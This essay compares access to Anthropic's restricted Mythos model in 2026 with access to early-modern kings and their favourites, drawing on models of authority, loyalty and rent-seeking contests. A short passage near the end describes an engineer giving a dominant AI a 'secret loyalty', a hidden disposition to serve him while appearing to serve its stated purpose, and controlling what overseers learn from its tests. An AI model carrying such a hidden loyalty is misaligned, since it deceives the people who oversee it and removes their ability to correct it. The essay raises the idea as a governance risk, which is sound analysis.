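Some organisations kept their access because the order covered only the two new models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos among those that could still use the April preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Constantin thinks the wording of the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept Mythos.

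### The letters of 26 and 30 June

During the shutdown, the Commerce Department controlled access, and Anthropic had to negotiate to restore it. Tom Brown, a company co-founder, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that these were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Many were Fortune 500 companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. Foreign partners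 and some American ones therefore still had to wait, as did everyone who wanted Fable. Wingrove and Metz quote the letter but give no criteria for choosing the partners.

OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 on the same day, at the government's request, and gave a preview to a small group of partners. Wingrove and Metz wrote that the government had approved the partners, whereas the South China Morning Post carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had shared their details with the authorities. Approval would have made the government a gatekeeper for a second company, but receiving the details might only have let it see who had access. Altman said the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

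The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter set out what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The company also offered the government early access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and a large amount of computing power for research. Some of this extended work the two sides had been doing for nearly two years, and some was new.

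Anthropic had strong financial reasons to agree. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that those plans would suffer if the government might turn off the company's models at any time. Politico reported, however, that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After the shutdown, some European lawmakers said that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI that Europeans depended on.

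### Who has had access since July

In the second half of the year Anthropic gradually replaced its invitations with applications. On 21 August it opened Mythos 5 to users of Claude Security, a product that searches code for flaws, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These users received only set results, such as a description of a flaw or a proposed repair, and the model refused to carry out attacks. Using it this way was a little like handing a petition to one of Henry VIII's gentlemen and getting a signed paper back without seeing the king. Security professionals who needed more had to apply for it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*.

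On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted security professionals use its strongest models with fewer safeguards (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). The program now has three levels of access, and applicants request the one that suits their work. The old Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level.

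The current version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a listing in the software directory TrustList, organisations can apply for the model through the cyber programme or a similar one for the life sciences, and large business customers can reach it through Claude Security. Organisations that want it for ordinary office work or programming must use Fable or another model. Mythos costs the same as Fable, so approval is now a bigger obstacle than price.

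Since 30 November, US public-sector security teams have also been able to apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). They use the model on Amazon computers operated by US citizens, where approved customers can use it with data covered by US arms-export rules.

In December 2026, anyone can pay to use Fable, while Anthropic decides who can use Mythos. It is unclear whether officials still review the names. The Commerce Department still has the power to block access again. Anthropic has already lost its best model once, so it will probably want to know what officials think before it gives access to anyone controversial.

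### The security case for restricting access

Attackers and defenders need the same skill at finding flaws, but defenders also have to repair what they find, so they need more time. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals would have had it on the same day as the companies that maintain the world's software. Restricting it gave those companies a head start. This mattered because Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared large AI-driven cyberattacks in 2026.

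The model's discoveries make this fear reasonable. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

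How well they used the head start is less certain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the record had gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied that only the open-source work is visible from outside. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own products, the repair does not appear in Anthropic's public record. The two points are compatible, because large partners with paid engineers may have gained a lot from their early access while volunteers received more reports than they could handle.

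Anthropic's position also changed quickly. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable to the public. It said it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, but outsiders could fairly question how firm its earlier judgement had been.

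### The case that selective access favours insiders

Companies that sell security products compete partly on what they can detect. Axios argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had become "kingmakers" in that business, because access to their models now gives a company an advantage that once came from talent, data and infrastructure. A firm with Mythos might build products that a firm without it could not match, however good its engineers were. The developers also benefit, because they can make money from a dangerous model while keeping it from most people.

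The first list did little to calm such worries. It included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. OpenAI decided to vet thousands of defenders, which implied that a small group of big customers was too few and would leave everyone else's systems exposed. The veteran security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but he also thought people were right to worry. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough. That is weaker evidence if the models were told roughly where to look.

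The same list can improve security and also benefit insiders. A repair to Windows or Linux protects hundreds of millions of people who will never use Mythos, so a fair-minded outsider might well have chosen Microsoft and the Linux Foundation first. It is harder to say whether an outsider would have picked the same security vendors. Anthropic could have made its choices easier to judge by publishing its criteria in April, before it chose anyone, and letting someone else apply them.

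The case for the restricted release in April seems fairly strong. The case for the June order is weaker on the public evidence, because models already available to the public could do what had alarmed the government. Officials may have known something they did not publish, but Anthropic said it had seen nothing worse.

### How the contest resembled one at court

In April a company got access to Mythos because Anthropic chose it, and in late June because the Commerce Department allowed it. Nobody had a right to access in either case. For two and a half weeks in June an outsider needed the approval of both, because the government could forbid Anthropic to give someone access and Anthropic still ran the computers. Arlington and the bedchamber staff had divided control of access to Charles II in much the same way. But Arlington could ask the privy council to settle his dispute, while Anthropic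 had to settle its dispute with the same government that had blocked access.

Personal relations mattered as well. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic, and it evidently helped that Brown rather than Amodei went to see Lutnick. Families at Versailles also had to consider which of their members the king would tolerate.

The terms Anthropic accepted came out of private talks and applied to only one company. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, warned in discussing the Pentagon's dispute that "regulating by contract" gives the negotiating agency great power. Her warning also applies to the June letters. Anthropic itself asked for a transparent process, set out in law and applied equally to every developer.

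Still, Anthropic and the government both had to give reasons that outsiders could examine. Louis XIV could refuse a man for manners he disliked, but when the government cited a danger, Anthropic could test other models and publish what it found. In March a federal court in California had also temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, finding that it was meant to punish the company. Newspapers reported the White House's objection, the lobbying and the contents of Lutnick's letters, often within a day or two. Much of what historians know about access to kings comes from household rules and memoirs, which contain less about who asked for what.

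Competition between developers matters most. An organisation that Anthropic turned down in April could apply to OpenAI 16 days later, whereas a French nobleman had only one king to petition. But competition helps only if different people control the rival models. On 26 June the US government was limiting both companies' newest models, so a firm that it did not trust might have been denied both. The firm could still have downloaded a somewhat weaker open-weight model from China, which no American official could disable.

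## Favourites who governed in the ruler's name

Between about 1600 and 1660, someone other than the king did most of the governing in several of Europe's largest kingdoms. The duke of Lerma and then the count-duke of Olivares governed Spain, the duke of Buckingham was pre-eminent in England, and the cardinals Richelieu and Mazarin ran France. Axel Oxenstierna had a similar position in Sweden. Historians call such men minister-favourites, because they combined a chief minister's work with the monarch's personal trust. They could make decisions as large as ending a war, far beyond the favours a gentleman of the bedchamber might obtain, such as getting a lease signed for a friend.

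### Why kings needed favourites

The historian Jean Bérenger argued in 1974 that so many favourites at once could not be a coincidence. One cause was the amount of work. The king of Spain ruled Castile, Aragon, Portugal, Naples, Milan and an American empire, and many councils sent him reports that he was supposed to read and answer. According to *Las varias vidas del Duque de Lerma* ("the various lives of the duke of Lerma"; Feros, 2013), most Spanish political writers of the 1590s thought this system could not cope. They wanted a small group of trusted advisers to stand between the king and his councils. Some hoped that no adviser would gain more power than the rest, while others thought a single favourite was unavoidable or even best for the king. Philip II had already moved in this direction by raising a few advisers above the councils and then favouring one of them, Cristóbal de Moura.

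Kings also received far more requests for jobs, pensions and titles than they could judge. A favourite could act as a broker, telling the king which candidates were useful and telling the candidates whom to thank. He could also take the blame when requests were refused. Humanities' *The King's Favorite* (2008) reports that Lerma and his allies said a favourite could protect the king from his subjects' complaints.

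Feros reports that historians no longer treat favourites as a political aberration or as a simple product of weak monarchs. Hereditary succession had produced weak and lazy kings for centuries, so such kings alone don't explain why favourites flourished when they did. Asch (2016), in *Patronage, Friendship and the Politics of Access*, revisits the favourite's role under those three headings. Explanations based on workload leave out friendship, since a competent secretary could have dealt with the paperwork. Francis Bacon, who knew Buckingham well, thought that kings stood too far above their subjects to have friends unless they raised someone almost to their own level.

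### How Lerma won the prince

Francisco de Sandoval, the future duke of Lerma, became marquis of Denia in 1575 with no office, little income and no protector at court. In 1580 an uncle who was an archbishop got him a post as gentleman of the king's chamber, but it did him little good. Five years later he wrote to Philip II that his family was deep in debt and that without royal help he would have to retire to his estates in Valencia. Philip's reply was discouraging. He kept his distance from most people, and the men closest to him did not want another competitor.

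Lerma then turned to the heir, who was seven years old. He won over some of the prince's servants, gave the boy presents, flattered him and sent him secret messages. By the early 1590s many people in the palace considered him the prince's favourite. Philip II's advisers tried to break the connection in 1595 by making Lerma viceroy of Valencia, but he was back in Madrid by 1597, still in favour. In August 1598, the month before Philip died, Lerma became head of the prince's stables.

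This required few resources but a long wait, and it probably worked because the established courtiers had concentrated on the reigning king.

### Offices, relatives and a monopoly of advice

Under Philip III, Lerma kept the stables as *caballerizo mayor* and also became *sumiller de corps*, the officer in charge of the king's private rooms and of dressing him. Spangler explains in Dukes and Princes' *Lerma, Olivares and Haro* (2021) that the two offices together kept Lerma beside the king both indoors and on horseback. At most courts different noblemen held these posts, and Duindam notes that they jealously guarded the boundaries between them. A petitioner who failed with one nobleman could try the other, whereas in Spain after 1598 he would have had to approach Lerma either way.

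His relatives covered much of the rest. His wife ran the new queen's household, and his cousin Bernardo became archbishop of Toledo, the highest post in the Spanish church, and later head of the Inquisition. His son received his own dukedom. Lerma eventually took charge of the next heir's household as well, which made sense because he had risen through an heir's household himself. In 1601 he persuaded the king to move the court from Madrid to Valladolid, which Dukes and Princes puts down to his love of control.

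Lerma rarely sat in the councils. He read their reports, formed an opinion and talked to the king alone. He also had the government set up special committees, called *juntas*, that weakened the councils. Spain had no post of first minister, but Philip ordered every institution to obey Lerma's commands as if they came from the king. Feros adds that Lerma made peace with many ministers he had inherited, replaced those who could challenge him and promoted relatives and clients at every level of government. Many officials still owed him nothing.

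The yearly income of Lerma's family rose from 20,000 ducats in 1585 to about 150,000 in 1618, and the historian Patrick Williams puts it higher. Lerma also left debts of 400,000 ducats, partly because a favourite had to live almost like a king. Yet until 1621 his critics complained less about money than about his monopoly on the king's attention and favour. Spaniards valued the right to advise their king and expected him to distribute favours widely, so they objected when he listened to one man and rewarded that man's friends.

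### Whether Lerma decided policy

Historians disagree about how much favourites such as Lerma actually governed. Digital History's *Lerma and the beginning of the valimiento* (*valimiento* is the Spanish word for a favourite's period in power) describes Lerma and his successors as the real centre of government. But the thesis *The Court and Councils of Philip III of Spain* argues that real power lay with the administration. It studies the councils of state, war and finance through attendance registers and portrays their members as independent professionals. In this account, Lerma led no faction and cared about policy only when it affected his income or his standing with the king.

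The matter is hard to settle from the documents because Lerma hated writing things down. Most of what survives in his hand is short and about minor business, and some of it is unintelligible. Feros concedes that no paper sets out a plan of government, but he finds one consistent aim, to keep Spain out of wars it could not afford. Under Lerma, Spain made peace with England in 1604 and signed a twelve-year truce with the Dutch in 1609.

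On the day the truce was signed, the king approved the expulsion of the Moriscos, Spaniards descended from Muslims who had converted to Christianity. Lerma had opposed this several times, but in 1617 he explained that the expulsion was meant to quieten discontent over the truce. Other people had demanded it for decades, so Lerma was not its only cause, but about 300,000 people lost their homes partly because a favourite wanted to protect himself from anger over an unpopular peace. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Lerma had no hand in policy.

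### Lerma's fall

Lerma's allies were easier to attack than he was. Two of them, Pedro Franqueza and Lorenzo Ramírez de Prado, fell from power in 1607, and from 1613 his relatives and clients increasingly quarrelled with one another. The decisive argument came in 1618, after Bohemia rebelled against the Habsburg emperor, Philip's relative. Baltasar de Zúñiga, Olivares's uncle, led the council of state towards helping the emperor. In July Lerma objected that the crown had no money for another long war. The king sided with Zúñiga, and Spain joined what became the Thirty Years' War.

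On 4 October 1618 Philip III ordered Lerma to leave the court. Lerma's son, the duke of Uceda, had plotted against his father and took over both of his household offices. Lerma had prepared for trouble by becoming a cardinal, which protected him from prosecution. Uceda had no such protection. Olivares had won over the heir to the throne, and pushed Uceda out when Philip died in 1621. Uceda died in prison.

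One order from the king ended twenty years of near-monopoly, which counts against the idea that Philip III had become a puppet. It is less clear that he had started ruling for himself, since he had exchanged one family's advice for another's.

### Buckingham and Louis XIV

George Villiers, later duke of Buckingham, avoided the mistake that ruined Uceda. He met James I in 1614 and within two years was both a gentleman of the bedchamber and master of the horse, which gave him access to the king indoors and outdoors, as Lerma had had. He then befriended James's son Charles, who at first disliked him. In 1623 the two travelled to Madrid in a failed attempt to win Charles a Spanish bride. When James died in 1625, Buckingham remained the favourite under Charles.

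The Duke of Buckingham kept Charles I's favour despite military failures at Cádiz and the Île de Ré and an attempt by parliament to impeach him. He held it until August 1628, when John Felton, a discontented army officer, stabbed him to death in Portsmouth. Subjects had few peaceful ways to remove a favourite whom the king would not dismiss.

When his first minister, Mazarin, died in March 1661, the 22-year-old Louis XIV announced that he would not have another. He told his secretaries to sign nothing without his orders. In memoirs written for his son, which Humanities quotes, he said nothing was more shameful than a king who had "the mere title" while another man had all the functions. Jean-Baptiste Colbert ran the finances and the marquis de Louvois ran the army, but neither directed the whole government.

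The same memoirs contain a good defence of first ministers. Louis wrote that a first minister takes some of the king's glory but "unburdens you of your thorniest cares", and that he protects the king's rights because he enjoys them in the king's name. On this view a favourite is safe for the king because he would be nothing without him. Louis could reject the arrangement because, unlike most hereditary kings, he was willing to work at government for more than fifty years.

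### A model of formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples are company boards and managers, but the distinction applies just as well to Philip III, who had formal authority, and his minister Lerma, who had real authority.

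In the model, the two choose among several projects that look identical at first. Some would be disastrous. Either person can study them, at some cost in effort, and will then learn either everything about them or nothing. A ruler who has learned everything picks the project he likes best, whatever the minister wants. If the ruler has learned nothing, he approves the minister's proposal, because a choice of his own might be a disaster. The ruler's expected gain is

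*U* = *r*·*B* + (1 − *r*)·*m*·*a*·*B* − *c*

Here *r* is the probability that the ruler is informed, *m* the probability that the minister is, and *B* the value to the ruler of his own favourite project. The ruler gets an average share *a* of *B* from the minister's favourite project, so *a* measures how far their interests agree. The burden of the ruler's own effort is *c*.

Suppose *B* is 100, *r* is 0.1, *m* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.6. The ruler then makes 10% of the decisions and the minister effectively makes 72%. In the other 18% neither knows enough, and nothing happens. The ruler expects to gain 10 from his own decisions and about 43 from the minister's, before subtracting the cost of his effort.

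A more diligent ruler might raise *r* to 0.5. If the minister worked as hard as before, the expected gain would rise from 53 to 74. But a minister who expects the king to overrule him has less reason to study anything. If his effort fell in proportion to his chance of getting his way, *m* would drop to about 0.44 and the gain would be only 63. Louis XIV ruled in person and may have lost some of the gain for this reason.

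The minister may also prefer an ignorant ruler. If he keeps the king uninformed, he has a probability *m* of getting everything he wants. He benefits from informing the king only if the king's preferred project would give him a share of what he wants that is larger than *m*. With *m* at 0.8, he would keep quiet unless the king's choice gave him more than 80% of what his own would. Aghion and Tirole also show that subordinates gain real authority when their superior has too much to supervise or must decide in a hurry, as was normal for a seventeenth-century king.

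Lerma's career fits the model fairly well. He summarised the councils' reports, so Philip usually had nothing to compare with his advice. In July 1618 Zúñiga gave the king a worked-out alternative, and Philip used the formal authority he had never lost. But the model leaves out affection and assumes that the minister can't overthrow the ruler.

### Why a ruler might choose a weaker minister

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote that a foolish prince could get good advice by putting himself in the hands of one very able man, but that such a man would soon take the state from him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin formally modelled a similar idea in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (a vizier was a Muslim ruler's chief minister).

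In their model, an enemy may try to recruit the minister for a plot against the ruler. The minister gains by joining only if the plot is likely to succeed. An able minister is better at judging this, so he can wait for a good opportunity. A weak minister can't tell a strong plot from a hopeless one and is safer staying loyal. The ruler therefore faces a loyalty-competence trade-off. Rulers with strong enemies tend to choose mediocre ministers because they have the most to fear from able ones.

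A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an able minister produces 100 for the ruler, a weak one produces 60, and staying in power is worth another 200. The weak minister betrays with probability 0.05, the able one with probability *p*, and betrayal costs the ruler everything. The ruler should prefer the able minister if

(1 − *p*) × (100 + 200) > 0.95 × (60 + 200)

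The right-hand side is 247, so *p* has to be below about 0.18. If staying in power had no value of its own, the ruler would compare (1 − *p*) × 100 with 57 and could accept any *p* below 0.43. A secure ruler should therefore hire an able minister who would betray him with probability 0.1. If a powerful rival appeared and that probability rose to 0.3, the ruler should switch to the weak minister and accept the lower output.

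In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin himself called the published model a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016), the subordinate chooses his loyalty, and his choice affects how likely the dictator is to survive. Outside options plausibly matter a great deal, because a talented finance minister can hope that the next ruler will employ him too, so he has less reason than a talentless one to defend the current ruler.

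The minister-favourites are mixed evidence for the trade-off. Juan de Vitrián, a seventeenth-century writer, praised Lerma for his middling talent and ambition, and claimed that such men were best suited to government. But Richelieu was one of the ablest politicians in Europe, and Louis XIII kept him in office until Richelieu died. Perhaps Richelieu's position made his ability less dangerous. As a Catholic cardinal, he could not found a dynasty, and he had too many enemies among the French nobility to feel safe without the king. A ruler can keep *p* low by choosing someone who could never take his place.

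### Controllers who depend on their engineers

Neither model is about AI, but by inference from economics and court history, both have an implication for arrangement 1, in which people control a dominant AI. The controllers would have formal authority over how the system was trained and used, but most of them would probably be unable to read the training code, judge the test results or tell whether a safeguard worked. They would have to rely on the few people who could, and would usually approve the changes those people recommended, or nearly all of them when decisions were rushed.

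Something like this can already happen to governments. The Commerce Department had the legal power to issue its June order against Anthropic, but it relied on a finding from Amazon.

The engineer to worry about would be one who, like Lerma, held two posts that ought to check each other. If he both trained the model and ran the tests on it, he could decide what the controllers learned about his own work. His influence might also be harder to remove than a favourite's. Lerma lost his power the day Philip sent him away, but an engineer could give the system a secret loyalty that would remain after he left, a hidden disposition to serve him while appearing to serve its stated purpose.

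Fear of betrayal could push controllers towards the weak minister. Control of a dominant AI might be worth far more to them than anything an engineer produced in a year. If staying in power were worth 2,000 in the calculation above, instead of 200, the controllers should reject the able candidate once his probability of betrayal exceeded about 0.07. They might then staff an extremely dangerous project with relatives, old friends and people who never argued, and the public would bear much of the risk of the resulting mistakes.

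There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen. Many founders of AI companies understand the technical work themselves, though their successors may not. Engineers work in teams and can check one another's code, while Lerma talked to the king alone. Controllers might also ask an AI to explain the work, though that would replace one trusted adviser with another. An engineer who disagrees with his employer today can join a competitor. If one AI were dominant, he would have nowhere comparable to go, which might make him more loyal or just more afraid to report a problem.

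Evidence from inside AI companies could test the inference. Records of major decisions would show whether executives rejected technical recommendations more often when a second team had reported to them separately. If the rate was about the same either way, the first model would be a poor guide. The trade-off between loyalty and competence predicts that after a leak or an attempted takeover, managers would fill sensitive posts with people who were closer to them but less able than those they replaced. Personnel records and past performance reviews could show whether they did.

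## Rival factions and the cost of competing for favour

For twenty years Lerma kept most rivals away from Philip III. Where no favourite had such control, several factions spent time and money competing for the ruler's favour. Elias thought that Louis XIV used this expense to control his nobles. A simple economic model suggests that rivals will spend heavily whether or not the ruler intends to control them this way.

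### Elias's gilded cage

In Elias's account, French nobles first lost the means to resist the king and then came to depend on him for money. From the sixteenth century, governments became more bureaucratic and armies more tightly regimented, which deprived noble families of much of their independence. The Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653, was their last serious attempt to keep it. According to *Norbert Elias, The Court Society*, a University of Oregon summary for students, nobles then felt great pressure to attend the king, but life at court was ruinously expensive, so they needed his favour to pay for it.

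Courtiers could not easily economise. According to University College Dublin Press's description of *The Court Society*, rank rather than income determined what they spent, down to the details of their houses. A duke with poor estates still had to live like a duke, and a royal pension might be his only way to afford it.

Louis also showed publicly whom he favoured by choosing which courtiers could attend him when he got up, walked in the park and went to bed. He gave up almost nothing by granting these honours. Nobles competed for them because closeness to the king had come to matter more than the age of a family or its power in the provinces. The nobility as a whole was also useful to him because, as Šņitņikovs (2011) explains, its function was now mostly to balance the growing power of the towns and the bourgeoisie. Elias called Versailles a "gilded cage" and thought that etiquette eventually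 trapped even the king.

### Duindam's criticism and what survives it

Elias wanted to explain how a mediocre man who had inherited a throne could rule effectively. Duindam objects that the explanation works only for "mastermind-kings", who could manipulate friends and enemies through an endless polite battle of gestures and phrases. Hereditary succession did not reliably produce such men. Dinges (1996), reviewing Duindam's *Myths of Power*, points out that kings also did not get steadily better at using ceremony. Charles V handled it with more assurance in the sixteenth century than Louis XV did two hundred years later.

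Duindam also denies that court nobles had lost their political power, since most of them held political office as well as high rank. Dinges lists several more of the book's objections to Elias. Ancestry still determined rank, and Louis respected it. Every faction at court included people from different social groups, so it is hard to see the king as balancing nobles against bourgeois. Elias relied heavily on Saint-Simon, who spoke for a frustrated group of nobles. His argument was also circular, because he treated the taming of the nobles as both a condition of the king's reform of manners and its result.

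Roger Mettam, a historian whom Spangler cites, made the more modest suggestion that Louis kept great nobles close so that they could not cause trouble elsewhere, a plan that a king of ordinary intelligence could have devised. For example, the duke of La Rochefoucauld, as master of the hunt, had to attend the king all year and so had no time to make mischief on his estates in Poitou.

Dinges thinks Elias's theory survives as a study of how people at court depended on one another, provided that historians remember that kings needed nobles too. Duindam (2024), in *A Global Social History of Princes, Courts and Elites*, describes court elites as the people who connected the centre to the provinces, so a king who ruined them all would have damaged his own government. The problem of expense at court also survives, because nobles who wanted the same office had reason to outspend each other even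 if the king was neither clever nor attentive.

### A contest for one prize

In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that people who compete for a privilege use up resources that could have produced something. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, repeat his comparison with theft. A successful theft only moves money from one person to another, but the time that every thief, successful or not, spent planning is lost. Influence costs are losses of the same kind, made up of the resources that competitors use to win a decision-maker's favour instead of producing something.

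Tullock later modelled such a competition as a kind of lottery. Suppose *n* equal factions want the right to fill every royal post in a province, which is worth *V* to each of them. A faction's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total spending, and nobody gets any money back. If one faction spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, its expected gain is

*V*·*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

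It should go on spending until one more coin raises the value of its chances by exactly one coin. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

*V*·*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1

Because the factions are equal, they all end up spending the same amount. *Y* is therefore (*n* − 1)*x*, and total spending is *nx*. Substituting these into the equation gives

spending per faction: *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

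total spending: *nx* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

Each faction wins a prize worth *V* with probability 1/*n*, so after subtracting its spending it can expect to gain *V*/*n*². With *V* = 100, the results are:

| Factions | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of factions grows, each spends less but together they spend more. If five factions agreed to spend nothing and let the king draw lots, each could expect 20 instead of 4. But if four kept to the agreement, the fifth could win everything by spending a single coin. Competition therefore traps the factions in something like Elias's cage, even if nobody planned it.

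The model also suggests how many factions will compete. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes a version in which people keep joining until they could earn as much by doing something productive. If the prize is worth 100 and a faction could earn 4 elsewhere, five would compete. If it could earn only 1, ten would compete, and together they would use up 90% of the prize's value in the competition. A court should therefore attract more rivals in a country that offers ambitious people few other careers.

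On average, rational competitors never spend more in total than the prize is worth. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that overconfident competitors can, and that overconfidence also draws more of them into the contest. But when confidence is already high relative to the number of competitors, any further increase makes them spend less.

### Unequal factions, paid gatekeepers and permanent prizes

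Factions spend less in total when they value the prize unequally. By Hillman and Long's formula, two factions that each value it at 100 spend 50 between them. If one values it at 100 and the other at 25, the total is (100 × 25)/(100 + 25) = 20. The keener faction spends 16 of that and wins four times out of five. A third faction that values the prize at only 40 does best to stay out if the other two value it at 100.

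A head start has a similar effect. Suppose two factions both value the prize at 100, but the king likes one of them better, so that it would win 80% of the time if they spent the same. From Corchón's results, each would then spend 16, for a total of 32, compared with 50 if the king had no preference. They spend most when he has no preference. So a king who wanted his nobles to ruin themselves should have kept the factions evenly matched, as Elias thought Louis did, though an indecisive king might have had the same effect without intending it.

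How much factions spend also depends on how closely the ruler compares their offers. If the biggest spender always wins a favour worth 100, equal factions spend 100 in total on average, however many there are. They would spend nothing if the ruler's decisions did not depend on spending.

A faction also has to persuade its own members to contribute. If it wants something they will all enjoy, such as a change in the official religion, each member would rather leave the contributing to the others. In the simplest version of the model, only the member who cares most contributes anything, and a large faction contributes no more in total than a small one. Pensions and offices, by contrast, have to be divided, so each extra member reduces the others' shares, and a small faction may compete harder than a large one.

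So far all the spending has been wasted. If the factions instead pay the 80 to a gatekeeper, such as a chamberlain who decides whose petition the king will read, the money only changes hands. But the chamberlain's post is now worth 80, and five people competing for it would waste 64. Hillman and Long describe bureaucracies in which officials pass part of their bribes upwards and people compete at every level. Spangler writes that in France the Grand Master, who headed the royal household, made a great deal of money by selling positions in his department. Bribes can also do harm because an official may favour whoever pays over whoever would do the job best.

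Making a prize permanent mostly affects when factions spend, rather than how much. Suppose a privilege brings in 5 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, holding it permanently is worth 100 today, so five factions would together spend 80 on a single contest. If the king awarded it every year instead, they would spend 4 a year indefinitely, which is also worth 80 today. In practice the totals would probably differ. Last year's winner might have a head start, which would reduce spending on later contests. Factions would also spend less on a "permanent" privilege if they expected the next king to cancel it.

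### Why companies limit their own managers

A ruler can rarely stop people competing for his favour simply by ignoring everyone who tries to please him. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explain why in a chapter mainly about companies, published in Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). A manager may promise to promote the most productive worker, but when the post becomes vacant, he will want to give it to whoever looks best qualified. Workers expect this, so they spend time polishing their credentials instead of working. The manager also can't stop listening to his staff, because he needs them to tell him what is going on.

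Milgrom and Roberts use the term "influence costs" more broadly, to include the bad decisions that lobbying causes and the losses from preventing it. One way to prevent lobbying is to limit what managers can decide. Some universities make each school fund itself from its own income, so professors gain little by complaining to the president that another school has more. Japanese companies promoted people largely by seniority and kept pay differences small, which gave employees less to lobby for. Such rules sometimes put the wrong person in a job or drive away good staff. Milgrom (1988) argues in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* that the best decisions to take away from managers are those that matter a great deal to the people competing but little to the organisation. Powell agrees in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm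 Boundaries* that rigid practices that otherwise look inefficient can be worth having because they discourage lobbying.

A promise not to interfere is much weaker than a real limit on the power to interfere. In 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and resolved to run it as an independent company. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Houston had been paying its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive said the same standard of pay had to apply to everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that other divisions had envied the bonuses, or that head office had seen a chance to save money. They can't prove either explanation, but in both cases Houston's staff had reason to worry as long as head office could change their pay.

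French kings may have reduced influence costs by accident when they promised offices to the holders' sons, since fewer people will spend years courting a king for a post that is already promised. A company's owners want to reduce these costs because they pay for the time their employees waste. But on Elias's account, Louis XIV benefited when his nobles spent too much, so he would have had no reason to limit his own discretion. Someone else may have to limit a ruler's discretion. Milgrom and Roberts cite the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which England's parliament restricted what the crown could do and the economy gained enormously.

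### What the model leaves out

Lobbyists generally appear to spend much less than the model predicts, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, argues that this may be because more than one group can often win. In his model, though, such contests lead to more total effort and waste. Competitors may also spend less when they don't know how many rivals they have. The model is therefore better at showing what raises or lowers influence costs than at predicting their size.

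In the model, losers accept defeat. At real courts, some plotted or rebelled, and Henri III had the duke of Guise murdered rather than risk being outspent by him. Permanent prizes are probably the most dangerous, because a faction that expects to be shut out forever has less to lose by fighting.

The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing and can put a price on it. The religious factions at Edward VI's court wanted different kinds of church, and a sincere Protestant would not have given up his kind of church for a pension. Such people may spend more than the expected profit would justify and refuse deals that would leave both sides richer.

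Lobbying can also be useful. A petitioner may tell the king that a bridge has collapsed, and rival advisers may expose each other's lies. Matejka and De Waegenaere (2000), in *Organizational Design and Management Accounting Change*, find that limiting communication reduces influence costs but makes decisions worse. The effort to win access may itself benefit other people. Companies that wanted Mythos in June 2026 had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and any that improved their defences to qualify also made their customers safer.

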